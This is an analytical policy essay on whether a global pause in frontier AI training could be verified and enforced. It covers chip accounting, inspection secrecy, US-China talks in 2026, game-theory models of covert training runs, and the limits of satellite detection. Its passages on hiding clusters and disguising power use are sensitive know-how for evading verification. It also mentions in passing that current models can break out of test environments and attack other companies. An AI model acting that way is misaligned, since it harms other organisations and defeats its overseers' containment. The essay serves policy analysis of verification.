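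Inspections would have to become more precise as the number of chips grew. To rule out a diversion of 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has 200 million, inspectors would have to account for 99.75% of them. With two billion, the figure would rise to 99.975%. A hidden project of fixed size would look smaller relative to the growing total, but it would also be easier to overlook, especially if someone ran it on a small fraction of the declared chips.

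Close monitoring would expose much private activity by giving governments physical access to most of what people ask AI systems to do. The plan would limit the strongest privacy protection, under which operators keep no record of a user's requests, to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. The AI Futures Project replied to the critic that the plan would still work if a much larger share of chips had this protection. But inspectors would then need another way to tell whether those chips were serving customers or generating attempts for a forbidden training run.

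Each government would also have to inspect the arrangements for ending the deal, to confirm that the other side could destroy its chips in time and that the other side's reserve held no more than the two had agreed.

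## The case that a pause cannot be enforced or would do harm

Sceptics expect that if a government orders a pause, the developers who obey will mostly be those who were already careful. Some of them add that a pause would do harm even if everyone obeyed it, because safety research would stall and somebody would need a great deal of power to enforce it. Either objection would be enough to defeat the proposal, so an advocate has to answer both.

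### Careful developers stop and others carry on

Opponents of a pause set out this argument at length in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. They expected that governments would probably not adopt the pause advocates would design, but one that covered only some Western countries. They predicted that the researchers who cared least about safety would then join laboratories abroad, often by working remotely. Others would run illegal projects inside the pausing countries on chips rented from abroad. Governments that hadn't paused would try to attract the work, and developers who stayed within the law would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model.

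Whether this makes the world more dangerous depends on how much the remaining developers expand. Suppose that careful developers do a share $c$ of frontier work, and that a unit of careless work is $k$ times as risky as a unit of careful work. If the careful developers stop completely and the careless ones multiply their work by $m$, the total risk rises when

$$m > 1 + \frac{c}{(1-c)\,k}$$

If careful developers do 80% of the work and careless work is twice as risky, careless developers would have to triple their output before the pause did net harm. If careless work is ten times as risky, they would only have to expand by 40%. These numbers are invented. The formula also makes the pause look somewhat worse than it should, because it treats work far behind the frontier as no safer than work at the frontier.

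The best reply is that researchers can move in a week but large numbers of chips can't, which limits how fast evaders can grow. The American export controls described earlier support both sides. Chinese developers turned to rented chips abroad, and the US government then extended its rules to some of the data centres they used. So work does relocate, but a government with influence over the chip supply can pursue it.

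The 2023 argument also assumed a pause that left hardware alone and didn't bind every major country. The MIRI draft and Plan A would control chips and include China. The opponents doubted that governments would agree to anything so broad, because each country would gain by staying out, or by signing and cheating. They rejected the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent because those weapons are far less useful than advanced AI would be. Chip controls would therefore address much of the enforcement problem only if governments could first reach an agreement.

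They also worried that a pause would hold back safety research. Engineers make complicated things safe by trying them and fixing what goes wrong, so researchers limited to GPT-4 would soon run out of things to learn. The critics pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when AI safety researchers had no general-purpose system to study and produced a lot of theory that has not held up well. A pause today would be less limiting, because researchers would still have models that can break out of test environments and attack other companies. Those models would probably give them enough problems to study for a year or two. The objection is much stronger for a ten-year pause. The critics also feared that capability would jump suddenly when the pause ended.

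### A black market in training

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* updates the argument for 2026. It records a conversation between a pause advocate and antra, a contributor at Anima Labs, who agrees that AI is developing too fast but thinks a pause would make things worse.

Antra argues that serious capabilities research doesn't take that much money or computing, but few people outside the big companies do it now because everyone expects the frontier companies to get there first. A pause would remove those competitors and give small groups a reason to try, and the threat of regulation would scatter their work across grey and black markets.

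AI also differs from other forbidden technologies in that its owner can benefit from it secretly. A nuclear weapon can't deter anyone until its owner reveals it, but a secret AI model can write software, analyse intelligence or plan a political campaign. Antra therefore thinks an AI treaty would have to do more than make cheating inconvenient, which security officials often consider good enough. Antra estimates that regulation of the training of new models could last three or four years at most before somebody defected.

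That estimate is a guess from an informal chat, as is antra's claim that a huge amount of untracked computing already exists. Even if the estimate is right, it is an objection to a decade-long halt, not to one of eight weeks or a year. Small groups might well discover better methods, but like any covert developer, they would need either a large cluster or a copy of an existing frontier model's weights to get near the frontier.

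Antra also expects the politics to go badly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an incident leads to good regulation and a 50% chance that it leads to bad regulation that permanently damages safety work. Antra wouldn't take that bet, and thinks only someone very pessimistic about the alternative would. Antra also doesn't think politicians would ever lift a pause.

The advocate replied that a pause could restrict only the largest models, so smaller companies could still work legally, and that people could draft good rules before the next crisis. Antra answered that professional politicians would rewrite any such plan when it mattered. The advocate became more wary of a pause but still thought a treaty like Plan A was possible. Drafting early seems worthwhile even if antra is right about politicians, because they will probably act after a serious incident with or without a decent draft.

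Antra claimed that any one of these weaknesses, if real, would make a pause infeasible. This seems too strong. Cheating matters a great deal if one covert project could overtake everyone else, but if it couldn't, a pause with some cheating could still gain useful time.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments have to agree to inspections before inspectors can catch cheating. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. This story appears in an article in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defence and foreign policy, as a warning to anyone designing limits on AI.

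A simple calculation shows how little the science could settle. Suppose that instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose $k$ sites at random. Their chance of finding at least one test would be

$$1 - \binom{45}{k} \Big/ \binom{50}{k}$$

which is about 28% for three inspections and 55% for seven. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious sites, but no seismologist could have said which chance was high enough. As War on the Rocks puts it, each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government would accept. Each extra visit was also an extra opportunity to spy. The two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language as well, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors, and both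 countries went on testing underground for decades.

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare partly because a state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but what it sees may help it in a later war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem depends on the technology. A missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who checks it may learn trade secrets that have nothing to do with weapons.

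An AI data centre is large and easy to see from outside, like a missile silo, but the same chips may serve customers, run permitted research and analyse intelligence. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

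Better monitoring technology only partly solves the problem. Automated analysis of satellite images and power use lets inspectors learn more without entering a building, but it also lets them infer more from whatever they collect. A series of brief compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with hiring and supply records. A rival could also store the reports and extract more from them in ten years, with better AI. If a government discloses less to limit these risks, opponents of the agreement at home and abroad can cite the remaining doubt about compliance to demand more inspections.

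The article's own answer is "filterability". The inspection equipment should separate the fact inspectors need from everything else, so that protecting secrets doesn't depend on inspectors promising to ignore what they see. The inspected country should also be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. For example, chips could produce a cryptographic proof that a run stayed within its limit without revealing how the run worked. The article concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

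Another way to expose fewer secrets is to choose a rule that takes less information to verify. Confirming that a site has stopped reveals far less than confirming that its training stayed under a capability ceiling. Plan A needs the more intrusive checks, but fewer secrets would be at stake because companies would already have published most of their methods. Military work and customers' data would still need protection.

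### When the leader expects to stay ahead

War on the Rocks also considers a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, with no caps. Each government would get warning of what its rival was building. The agreement would appeal to both if neither expected a small lead to last, and if a surprise would force either into an expensive emergency effort to catch up.

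A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to take part, however good the monitoring was, because warning would help its rival respond. A pause would require the leader to give up even more.

On most of the estimates above, the American lead is only months. The Institute for Progress reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could do all of their companies' AI research by 2028. If that let the leading country pull further ahead each month, a short lead might become a lasting one. That country would then have the least reason to stop when supporters of a pause most want it to.

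The main counterargument is that the leader could lose control of whatever it builds. This argument persuades only governments that believe in the danger, and the same is true when it is used against cheating. The incidents of 2026 have made the danger easier to believe in.

### What Washington and Beijing have said and done

The US and Chinese governments responded coldly in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower AI development, including cooperation with China. President Donald Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Amodei had also asked Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales to China, and the state-run Global Times described his essay as a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry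 spokesman, said that fearmongering and vicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. The governments promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a further exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

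In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China AI dialogue had begun and that its channel would let either country promptly warn the other about a serious incident. He also expected the two to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The channel partly resembles the modest warning agreement, but an incident report comes after something has gone wrong, and neither side can verify what the other reports.

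Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the meeting produced a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The leaders planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. It isn't clear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue in November.

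Neither government has agreed to limit training, and the two countries have kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls on China again. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that the agreement on military AI wouldn't affect the race, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" with China and was open to reasonable rules that didn't destroy "trillions of dollars of value". But Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins", which is close to the belief that would keep a leader out of any agreement. In a speech in Shenzhen, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

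This record gives sceptics good reason to doubt that a treaty is near. But within two weeks, the two governments went from denouncing the idea of a slowdown to setting up a channel for AI incidents. Some of their objections are about fairness. Trump fears that China would overtake the United States if it slowed down, and Beijing suspects that a slowdown is a way to hold China back. A pause that bound both countries equally, and that both could verify, would partly address these concerns, but not Trump's concern about the money at stake.

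### Building the tools before deciding

In the Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks, especially if governments regulate badly. They want the United States to prepare for a slowdown without committing to one.

If a slowdown became necessary, they would make it conditional. The government would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. Companies that crossed one would get incentives to move chips and staff into serving customers, building applications, or making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The Institute for Progress worries that without such a plan, a frightened public could push politicians into something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

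Several of its recommendations concern verification. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would get at least $84 million a year for all its work and would set up a consortium with industry to develop verification tools. The consortium would provide hardware for testing the tools, run prize competitions funded by philanthropists, and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Government research agencies would fund further work, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing without the other country's help. American officials would use the dialogue with China to prepare joint verification measures.

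The verifiable data centre could provide badly needed evidence on the 1963 problem of verifying compliance without exposing secrets. One team could try to hide a forbidden training run there while another tried to extract the operator's secrets from the compliance reports. A government would then have some idea of what secrets it might lose to an inspection regime before agreeing to one.

The group also wants any measure to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, which is the main worry in the selection argument. However, its plan to extend the American lead through tighter chip controls may work against its diplomacy. The group thinks a larger lead would provide time and bargaining power, but Beijing is likely to see the controls as containment and become more suspicious of American inspectors.

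### Objections that better detection wouldn't answer

If inspectors could reliably find hidden chips and recognise forbidden training, the selection argument would be much weaker. Evaders would have fewer places to train models, and a government could pause without trusting its rival.

The secrecy problem is only partly technical. Reports that can be filtered might reduce it, but a detector that reveals more about everything would make it worse. Even with a perfect sensor, officials would have to decide whether an irregularity was a mistake or a covert project, and a leader who wanted to preserve the agreement might explain the evidence away.

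Some objections to a pause would remain even if sensors could detect every violation. A leader who expected to keep an advantage would still be unwilling to give it up, and it would still be unclear how dangerous the next model would be. Legislatures could still write bad rules or lift a pause too late, and safety researchers would still lack newer models to study.

One fear from 2023 was that an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause could become a permanent tyranny, and better detection would add to it. Inspections limited to large data centres would fall far short of that. But a long pause might require governments to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and to police research, and a regime good at both could be difficult to remove.

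## Does a longer pause make secret training more tempting?

Supporters of a short pause say that a cheat wouldn't have time to build anything useful. Supporters of a long halt worry about small yearly risks adding up, and antra, the critic in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, expects somebody to defect within three or four years. They are all making claims about how time changes the same bet, which can be written as a formula. A would-be violator should cheat when

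$$(1-P)\,V > P\,L + K$$

Here $P$ is the chance that inspectors catch the project before it pays off, $V$ is the gain if they don't, $L$ is the penalty if they do, and $K$ is the cost of hiding the project, which the violator pays either way. Solving for $P$ gives the highest risk worth taking:

$$P^* = \frac{V-K}{V+L}$$

Suppose the gain is 100, the penalty is 100 and the cost of concealment is 10. Then $P^*$ is 45%, so a violator who thinks the chance of getting caught is lower than that would expect to gain by going ahead. These numbers are invented, but $P^*$ depends only on their ratios.

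### How time changes each term

The chance of getting caught rises with time. If inspectors have the same chance $h$ of finding the project each month, then after $t$ months

$$P = 1-(1-h)^t$$

Most of the cost of concealment comes at the start. Ten thousand H100s cost about $400 million at the price given earlier. They would draw about 13 megawatts, based on scaling down a figure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. At eight cents a kilowatt-hour, that power would cost about $9 million a year. Guards and well-paid engineers who keep quiet would add to the yearly cost. But a violator that has already built the site has little financial reason to stop.

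The penalty depends on who imposes it and on how much of the pause remains.

The gain from secret training is the hardest term to estimate. It is zero while the violator is still equipping the building, then grows with the amount of computing done. It also depends on what everyone else has, so a hidden project gains more under a halt than under a slowdown. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an agreement by how much it raises the first defector's chance of winning the race, with a smaller increase making the agreement more stable. The defector also gives up whatever safety the agreement provided, so an agreement is also more stable if it greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe.

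A longer pause might make cheating less attractive by making compliance more valuable. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper by the economist Li Gan, models two countries that stop training but continue safety research. In its scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race, 27% if both first pause for a year and 7% if they pause for two. These figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe with a two-year pause is 79%.

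For some leaders $V$ could even be negative. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather stop if the other also stops, and races only because it fears that the other won't. If that is right and governments are rational, a treaty would hardly need enforcing, and inspections would serve to reassure each side that the other had stopped. But a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated would still have a positive $V$, and an inspector can't tell which kind of leader a country has.

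### Ten thousand hidden chips

Take a violator that secretly obtains 10,000 H100-equivalents, needs a year to set them up, and then runs them at 40% of their peak speed. Each month of training yields

$$10{,}000 \times (9.9\times10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (2.6\times10^{6}) \approx 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The table shows the total computing by the end of pauses of different lengths, and the chance that the project is still secret at three invented rates of discovery.

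| Length of pause | Hidden training, in FLOP | Still secret at 1% a month | At 3% a month | At 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 94% | 83% | 53% |
| 3 years | $2.5\times10^{26}$ | 70% | 33% | 2% |
| 10 years | $1.1\times10^{27}$ | 30% | 3% | Almost 0% |

Developers rarely publish the size of their largest runs, so any comparison is rough. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 chips for four to six months, in line with Fithian's estimate, the run used $4\times10^{26}$ to $6\times10^{26}$ FLOP at the speed and utilisation assumed here. Newer chips would raise that figure. The three-year project would reach roughly half of Astra's total, and the ten-year project would reach about twice that total.

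If the chance of getting caught is 3% a month, a violator who starts from nothing has no reason to cheat during a six-month pause. Over three years, the chance of getting caught rises to 67%, well above the 45% that the violator would accept. Over ten years, it is 97%. On these figures, cheating isn't worthwhile at any of the three lengths.

But the violator may not need to keep training until the pause ends. A crude way to estimate what the project can expect to achieve is to multiply the computing done by the chance that it is still secret. If the chance of detection is 3% a month, this figure peaks after about 45 months and then falls, because each further month adds less than it puts at risk. A violator in a ten-year pause could stop training after 45 months and scatter the chips. The 3% chance of staying secret for all ten years would deter only a violator that had to train for that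 long.

A government that wants a model for its own army or intelligence service can use it as soon as it is ready. A longer pause makes secret training more tempting for that government until the pause is long enough to complete its project, after which extra years make little difference. A company that wants to sell its model has to keep the secret until the pause ends. If it knows the end date, it can start late in the pause, so a ten-year pause is about as tempting as a four-year one.

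However, a longer pause gives more leaders the opportunity to train in secret. A country may have several leaders over ten years, and each can decide differently given the same odds. So the chance that somebody tries can keep rising even when each leader's temptation has levelled off.

### When a short pause is the tempting one

The result depends heavily on the discovery rate and on the year of set-up. If inspectors find only 1% of hidden projects a month, the peak moves from 45 months to just over nine years. If they find 10% a month, it moves to less than two years.

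A violator that hid its chips before the pause began would not need the year of set-up. The same 10,000 chips could then do about $6\times10^{25}$ FLOP in a six-month pause, more than the largest known runs of 2024, with an 83% chance of staying secret. Six months would be enough time, but whether the run is worth doing depends on how much the violator values a model of that size.

Now suppose the violator wants to match Astra, whose training run we assume used $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. The next table gives the chance that inspectors catch the project before it finishes.

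| Hidden cluster | Time to finish | Caught at 1% a month | At 3% a month | At 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, one year of set-up | 60 months | 45% | 84% | Over 99% |
| 10,000 chips, already hidden | 48 months | 38% | 77% | 99% |
| 100,000 chips, one year of set-up | 17 months | 16% | 40% | 83% |
| 100,000 chips, already hidden | 5 months | 5% | 14% | 40% |

The large existing cluster has a break-even point of 45%, so it is worth using even if inspectors have a 10% chance of finding it each month. The small unbuilt cluster about breaks even at a 1% monthly chance and isn't worth building at 3%. The two shouldn't really be compared at the same detection rate, because a larger site is easier to find, and 100,000 chips would cost ten times as much as 10,000. Still, the size of the hidden stock on the first day of the pause seems to matter more than the pause's length. *How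 to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that governments can't rule out sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence if the owner is actively hiding them, though the larger would be hard to conceal.

This also limits the advice to order a pause without warning. Surprise prevents companies from preparing for that particular pause, but it doesn't affect a site that a government built two years earlier because it feared a pause. The break-even calculation for a short pause is reassuring only if somebody has already looked for such sites.

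### Does the chance of discovery really add up?

The chance of detecting a covert project would probably change over the course of a pause, though the calculation so far treats each month's chance as equal and independent. Inspectors may be least capable at the start, since Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A's monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. But the violator would be shipping chips and pouring concrete during those years, when the project is easiest to see from outside. Later, inspectors would be better equipped, but the project would be harder to see. An engineer might also quit and reveal the project in any year.

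A violator can make itself harder to find by leaving its chips idle in a warehouse, where they draw no power and need hardly any staff. If it trains only in the last year of a long pause, inspectors have little chance of catching it during most of the earlier months, except through gaps in the sales records.

Even when the chips are running, monitoring them for longer doesn't always produce more evidence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies operators who disguise training at a site where a verifier can read the power meter. The verifier tests the readings in 300-second windows, with a 1% false-alarm rate per window. In one set of disguised runs, even the run that was hardest to detect triggered the alarm several times as often as an innocent site would, so a verifier who kept monitoring would eventually detect it. But for 25 disguised runs, the evidence from one of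 the tests did not grow on average, so that test would never flag them however long it ran.

A monthly detection rate may be a fair way to describe a secret that somebody might reveal at any time, but it doesn't suit a technical disguise that either works or doesn't. If a disguise has a 50% chance of defeating the sensor completely, even ten years of monitoring will catch at most half of the violators that use it.

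### Better methods on the same chips

The table of pause lengths shows FLOP, but the violator cares about capability, and a fixed hidden cluster becomes more useful each year as algorithms become more efficient.

Estimates of how fast methods would improve during a pause differ widely. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year. The AI Futures Project suggested a tenfold or hundredfold improvement for a covert project during the 2030s, which is only about 1.3 to 1.6 times a year.

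These rates compound to very different results. Suppose that the 10,000-chip cluster spends the last year of the pause on one large run, using the best methods available when the run starts. The run takes $1.25\times10^{26}$ FLOP. With the methods of the pause's first day, the same result would have needed much more:

| Gain in efficiency | Run in the last year of a 3-year pause | Run in the last year of a 10-year pause |
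|---|---|---|
| Tenfold in ten years | $2\times10^{26}$ | $1\times10^{27}$ |
| Hundredfold in ten years | $3\times10^{26}$ | $8\times10^{27}$ |
| Threefold every year | $1\times10^{27}$ | $2\times10^{30}$ |

Waiting ten years gives the violator the equivalent of about two Astras at the slowest rate and thousands at the fastest. The higher figure is hard to believe for a period when hardly anyone could test a new method on a large cluster. But even at the rate in the middle row, a ten-year pause is much more tempting than a three-year one, and $V$ grows without the violator buying any more chips. Of the ways a longer pause increases temptation, this growth has the largest effect, but it is also the least certain part of the calculation.

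Efficiency gains can also defeat a pause without any cheating. War on the Rocks distinguishes them from hidden clusters because a run that obeys the limit may produce what the limit was meant to prevent. A legal run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, would match Astra's $5\times10^{26}$ in less than six years if efficiency tripled every year, or in more than 13 years if it grew a hundredfold per decade. The pause would have failed by then, though secret training would be somewhat less tempting because people could do the same thing openly.

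### What a secret lead is worth when the pause ends

A company that trains secretly to sell a better model after the pause has to consider how quickly its rivals will catch up. That depends on the overhang, meaning how much chips and methods have improved during the pause. If computing power kept doubling every six months, developers would have about a quarter more of it after eight weeks and 64 times as much after three years.

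AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of AI progress after a pause ends. In one, developers jump to where they would have been without the pause, and in the other they resume at their old speed from where they stopped. The essay places the likely outcome between the two. A run of $10^{28}$ FLOP goes better for a team that did one of $10^{27}$ the year before, so spare chips can't replace all the missing experience. Developers also miss out on the revenue, investment and tools that AI progress would have brought in during the pause, which would have sped up later progress.

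A company that trained secretly during the pause would keep its lead much longer under the second model. Suppose it comes out of the pause two years ahead, and stays two years ahead because everyone resumes at the old speed. If its rivals can instead catch up within six months, it gains only six months of sales from its lead, which may not have justified the risk of cheating. A large overhang therefore reduces the commercial reward for breaking a pause, although it makes the end of the pause more dangerous.

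The one advantage left to a company that trained in secret would be that it could use the newly available chips sooner, because it would have done the intermediate runs its rivals had missed. None of this is a reason to worry less about a government that meant to use its model during the pause.

The restart also depends on how the rule ends. AI Impacts notes that a cap might expire, a court might strike it down, or politicians might repeal it after a shock from abroad. The essay recommends deciding in advance what will follow, ideally audits of training runs or a cap that rises gradually. Raising the cap gradually makes both overhang and a secret head start less useful. Another remedy is to let fewer chips accumulate. In response to Tom Davidson's criticism of Plan A's "dry tinder", *additional research for plan a* discusses a version of the plan that would do this.

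### Known end dates and doubtful ones

A penalty that lasts only as long as the pause gets weaker every month. Suppose a company caught at the start of a three-year pause loses its access to chips until the end, a loss worth 100. With three months left, the same punishment is a loss of about 8. The break-even chance of getting caught then rises from 45% to 83%, so inspectors would have to be almost twice as likely to find the project to deter it.

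In game theory, when two players know which round of a repeated game is the last, neither can be punished later for cheating in it. That makes cheating harder to deter in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Applied strictly, it implies that a pause with a fixed end would fail from the first day.

Training takes time, though, which prevents most of the unravelling. Somebody who first thinks of cheating three months before the pause ends can't build a site and finish a large run in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds the same in its example of a 36-month pause. After about month 32, a country that is behind can't catch up with the leader's frozen model before both are free to train again, so it no longer gains from the pause by starting a secret project. A project that began earlier and is due to finish just before the pause ends is more worrying. With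 100,000 chips and a year of set-up, such a project would start about 17 months before the end.

Inspectors can therefore use a fixed end date to decide when to look hardest, just as a cheat can use it to decide when to begin. Governments could restore the penalty by making it outlast the pause, for example by barring the violator from selling any model for three years after it is caught. They would have to write this into the original agreement, because every government will be busy competing once training restarts.

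When a pause might be extended, the temptation to train secretly depends on how long developers expect it to last, rather than on the length set in law. Suppose a six-month pause can be renewed for six months at a time, and developers think each renewal has an 80% chance. They then see a 64% chance that the pause will last at least 18 months and a 33% chance that it will last at least three years. A developer who would never build a secret site for a six-month pause might start preparing one on the first day in case the pause continues.

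Scher and colleagues propose a halt that lasts until superintelligence can be developed safely. It has no fixed end date, so nobody can time a secret training run to finish just before it ends. But antra argues that rational people can foresee politicians never lifting a pause. Anyone who believes this has no reason to wait for legal training to resume. A public test for ending the halt, with regular reports on how close researchers are to passing it, would probably help more than a promised date that few people believed.

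### Breakout time

Deterring most violators isn't enough if a single one could reach a dangerous capability. That risk depends on breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to get from the permitted level to the dangerous one. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used the same idea. American officials thought Iran could produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb within two or three months, and the agreement aimed to lengthen that to at least a year.

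A threshold is safe only if

$$D + R < B$$

where $D$ is the time inspectors take to find the violation, $R$ is the time governments take to answer it effectively, and $B$ is the breakout time. A model may be harmless in itself and still be a bad place to stop, if a violator could get from there to a dangerous model in a few months.

Pausing at a higher capability level leaves inspectors less time to detect secret training, particularly if AI systems help to build their successors. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a scenario in which development at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that capability range takes 15 months and the second half takes three. A pause at the halfway point would look cautious on a chart of capabilities, but it would leave inspectors one sixth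 of the time they would have if the pause came at the start.

The paper also shows how breakout time shrinks during a pause. If the leader stops, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from learning what the leader does, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. But in the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A follower that starts secretly after one year therefore catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7. An inspector who takes ten months to find the project would be in time if it began when the pause did, but not if it began a year later, even though neither country's declared AI had changed.

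A monitoring regime could be good enough to deter cheating and still be quite likely to miss a government that cheats anyway. In the paper's example, a 32% chance of discovery within the first 12-month window, or about 3.2% a month, is enough to deter the follower, because a follower that gets caught loses the benefits of the agreement and finds itself in a race. If it cheats anyway, it still has a 68% chance of succeeding. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, far more than either country in the example would be willing to pay for.

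Even deterrence becomes more expensive as the window shrinks. In the example, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive for the two countries after 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while a two-month delay in responding reduces it to 10.9. If the follower has as much computing as the leader, it catches up in only 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement is possible at the original price. These dates depend on illustrative values and aren't forecasts for a real treaty. The overall trend is more reliable than the dates. In this model, a pause that also froze the stock of chips would keep the window from shrinking, although better methods could still shorten it.

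The honest country also has to be willing to respond, which in the example means restarting its own training. If it believes that a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, it may prefer to stay paused even after discovering the cheating, and a follower that foresees this has little reason to fear getting caught. At that risk, the paper finds that the threat to restart only becomes believable after about six months of safety research. A response that doesn't involve racing, such as cutting off chips or disabling the hidden site, would avoid the problem if governments could carry it out in time.

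Faster verification helps on both counts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that if governments could check compliance almost in real time, a defector would have to complete its decisive move within perhaps hours. The length of the pause would then hardly matter for monitored chips, but this monitoring would not cover undeclared chips.

### What would settle the question

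Nobody has measured how the temptation to train secretly changes with the length of a pause. There has been no binding compute pause to study, and the companies that paused in 2026 chose their own terms. The AI Futures Project describes its modelling of covert projects as a current best guess, and *Agreements Have a Clock* says its scenario needs empirical measurements.

A government could estimate some of the missing numbers before a pause by having a team hide a cluster of known size, without telling the inspectors, and recording how long they take to find it. It would have to repeat this with different teams and include clusters that are already in place when the search begins. Past cases of smuggling and secret weapons programmes are a poor substitute, because the record leaves out the ones that were never discovered.

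Efficiency could be tested in a similar way. A group of good researchers could work for two years on a fixed number of chips, without access to new frontier models or unpublished methods, and then report how much less computing they needed to reach the same capability. If the computing needed fell by close to a factor of three each year, a ten-year pause would be very tempting to break, and chip controls alone would not prevent violations. The length of the pause would matter much less if the factor was closer to 1.3. A separate trial could give a small team a copy of a permitted frontier model and measure how quickly they improved it, since a violator with stolen weights wouldn't have to start from scratch.

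Leaders' beliefs about the gain from secret training and the penalty for it are harder to test, and they may change after one frightening incident. The search trial is probably the most urgent of these experiments, because a large cluster that is already hidden could undermine a pause of any length.

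## How much computing can be hidden, and for how long?

A large cluster that is already hidden when a pause begins can be used to break a short pause as easily as a long one. Published figures for how much computing could escape notice range from about 10,000 H100-equivalents to well over a million, but they measure different things. One is the size below which data centres start to go undetected in satellite imagery. Another is the number of chips smuggled into China, and a third is the share of the world's computing that a competent government could divert to a secret project.

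### Where satellites start to fail

*How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of detection at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents for an owner who isn't trying to hide. This estimate is based on a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts. It missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four, drawing 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The paper assumes that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, whereas the figure used in the previous section implies 13 megawatts.

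Four misses are weak evidence for a limit. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it doesn't show whether the program would recognise a 5-megawatt site. The paper acknowledges that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

Cooling is a separate reason to expect a limit of about this size. A building for 10,000 H100s can be as small as 2,000 square metres, but it has to get rid of 10 megawatts of heat. Operators usually do this with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building therefore looks unusual from above.

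An operator can cool 1,000 H100s with air-cooled chillers, which also sit on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units of the kind found in 43% of American commercial buildings.

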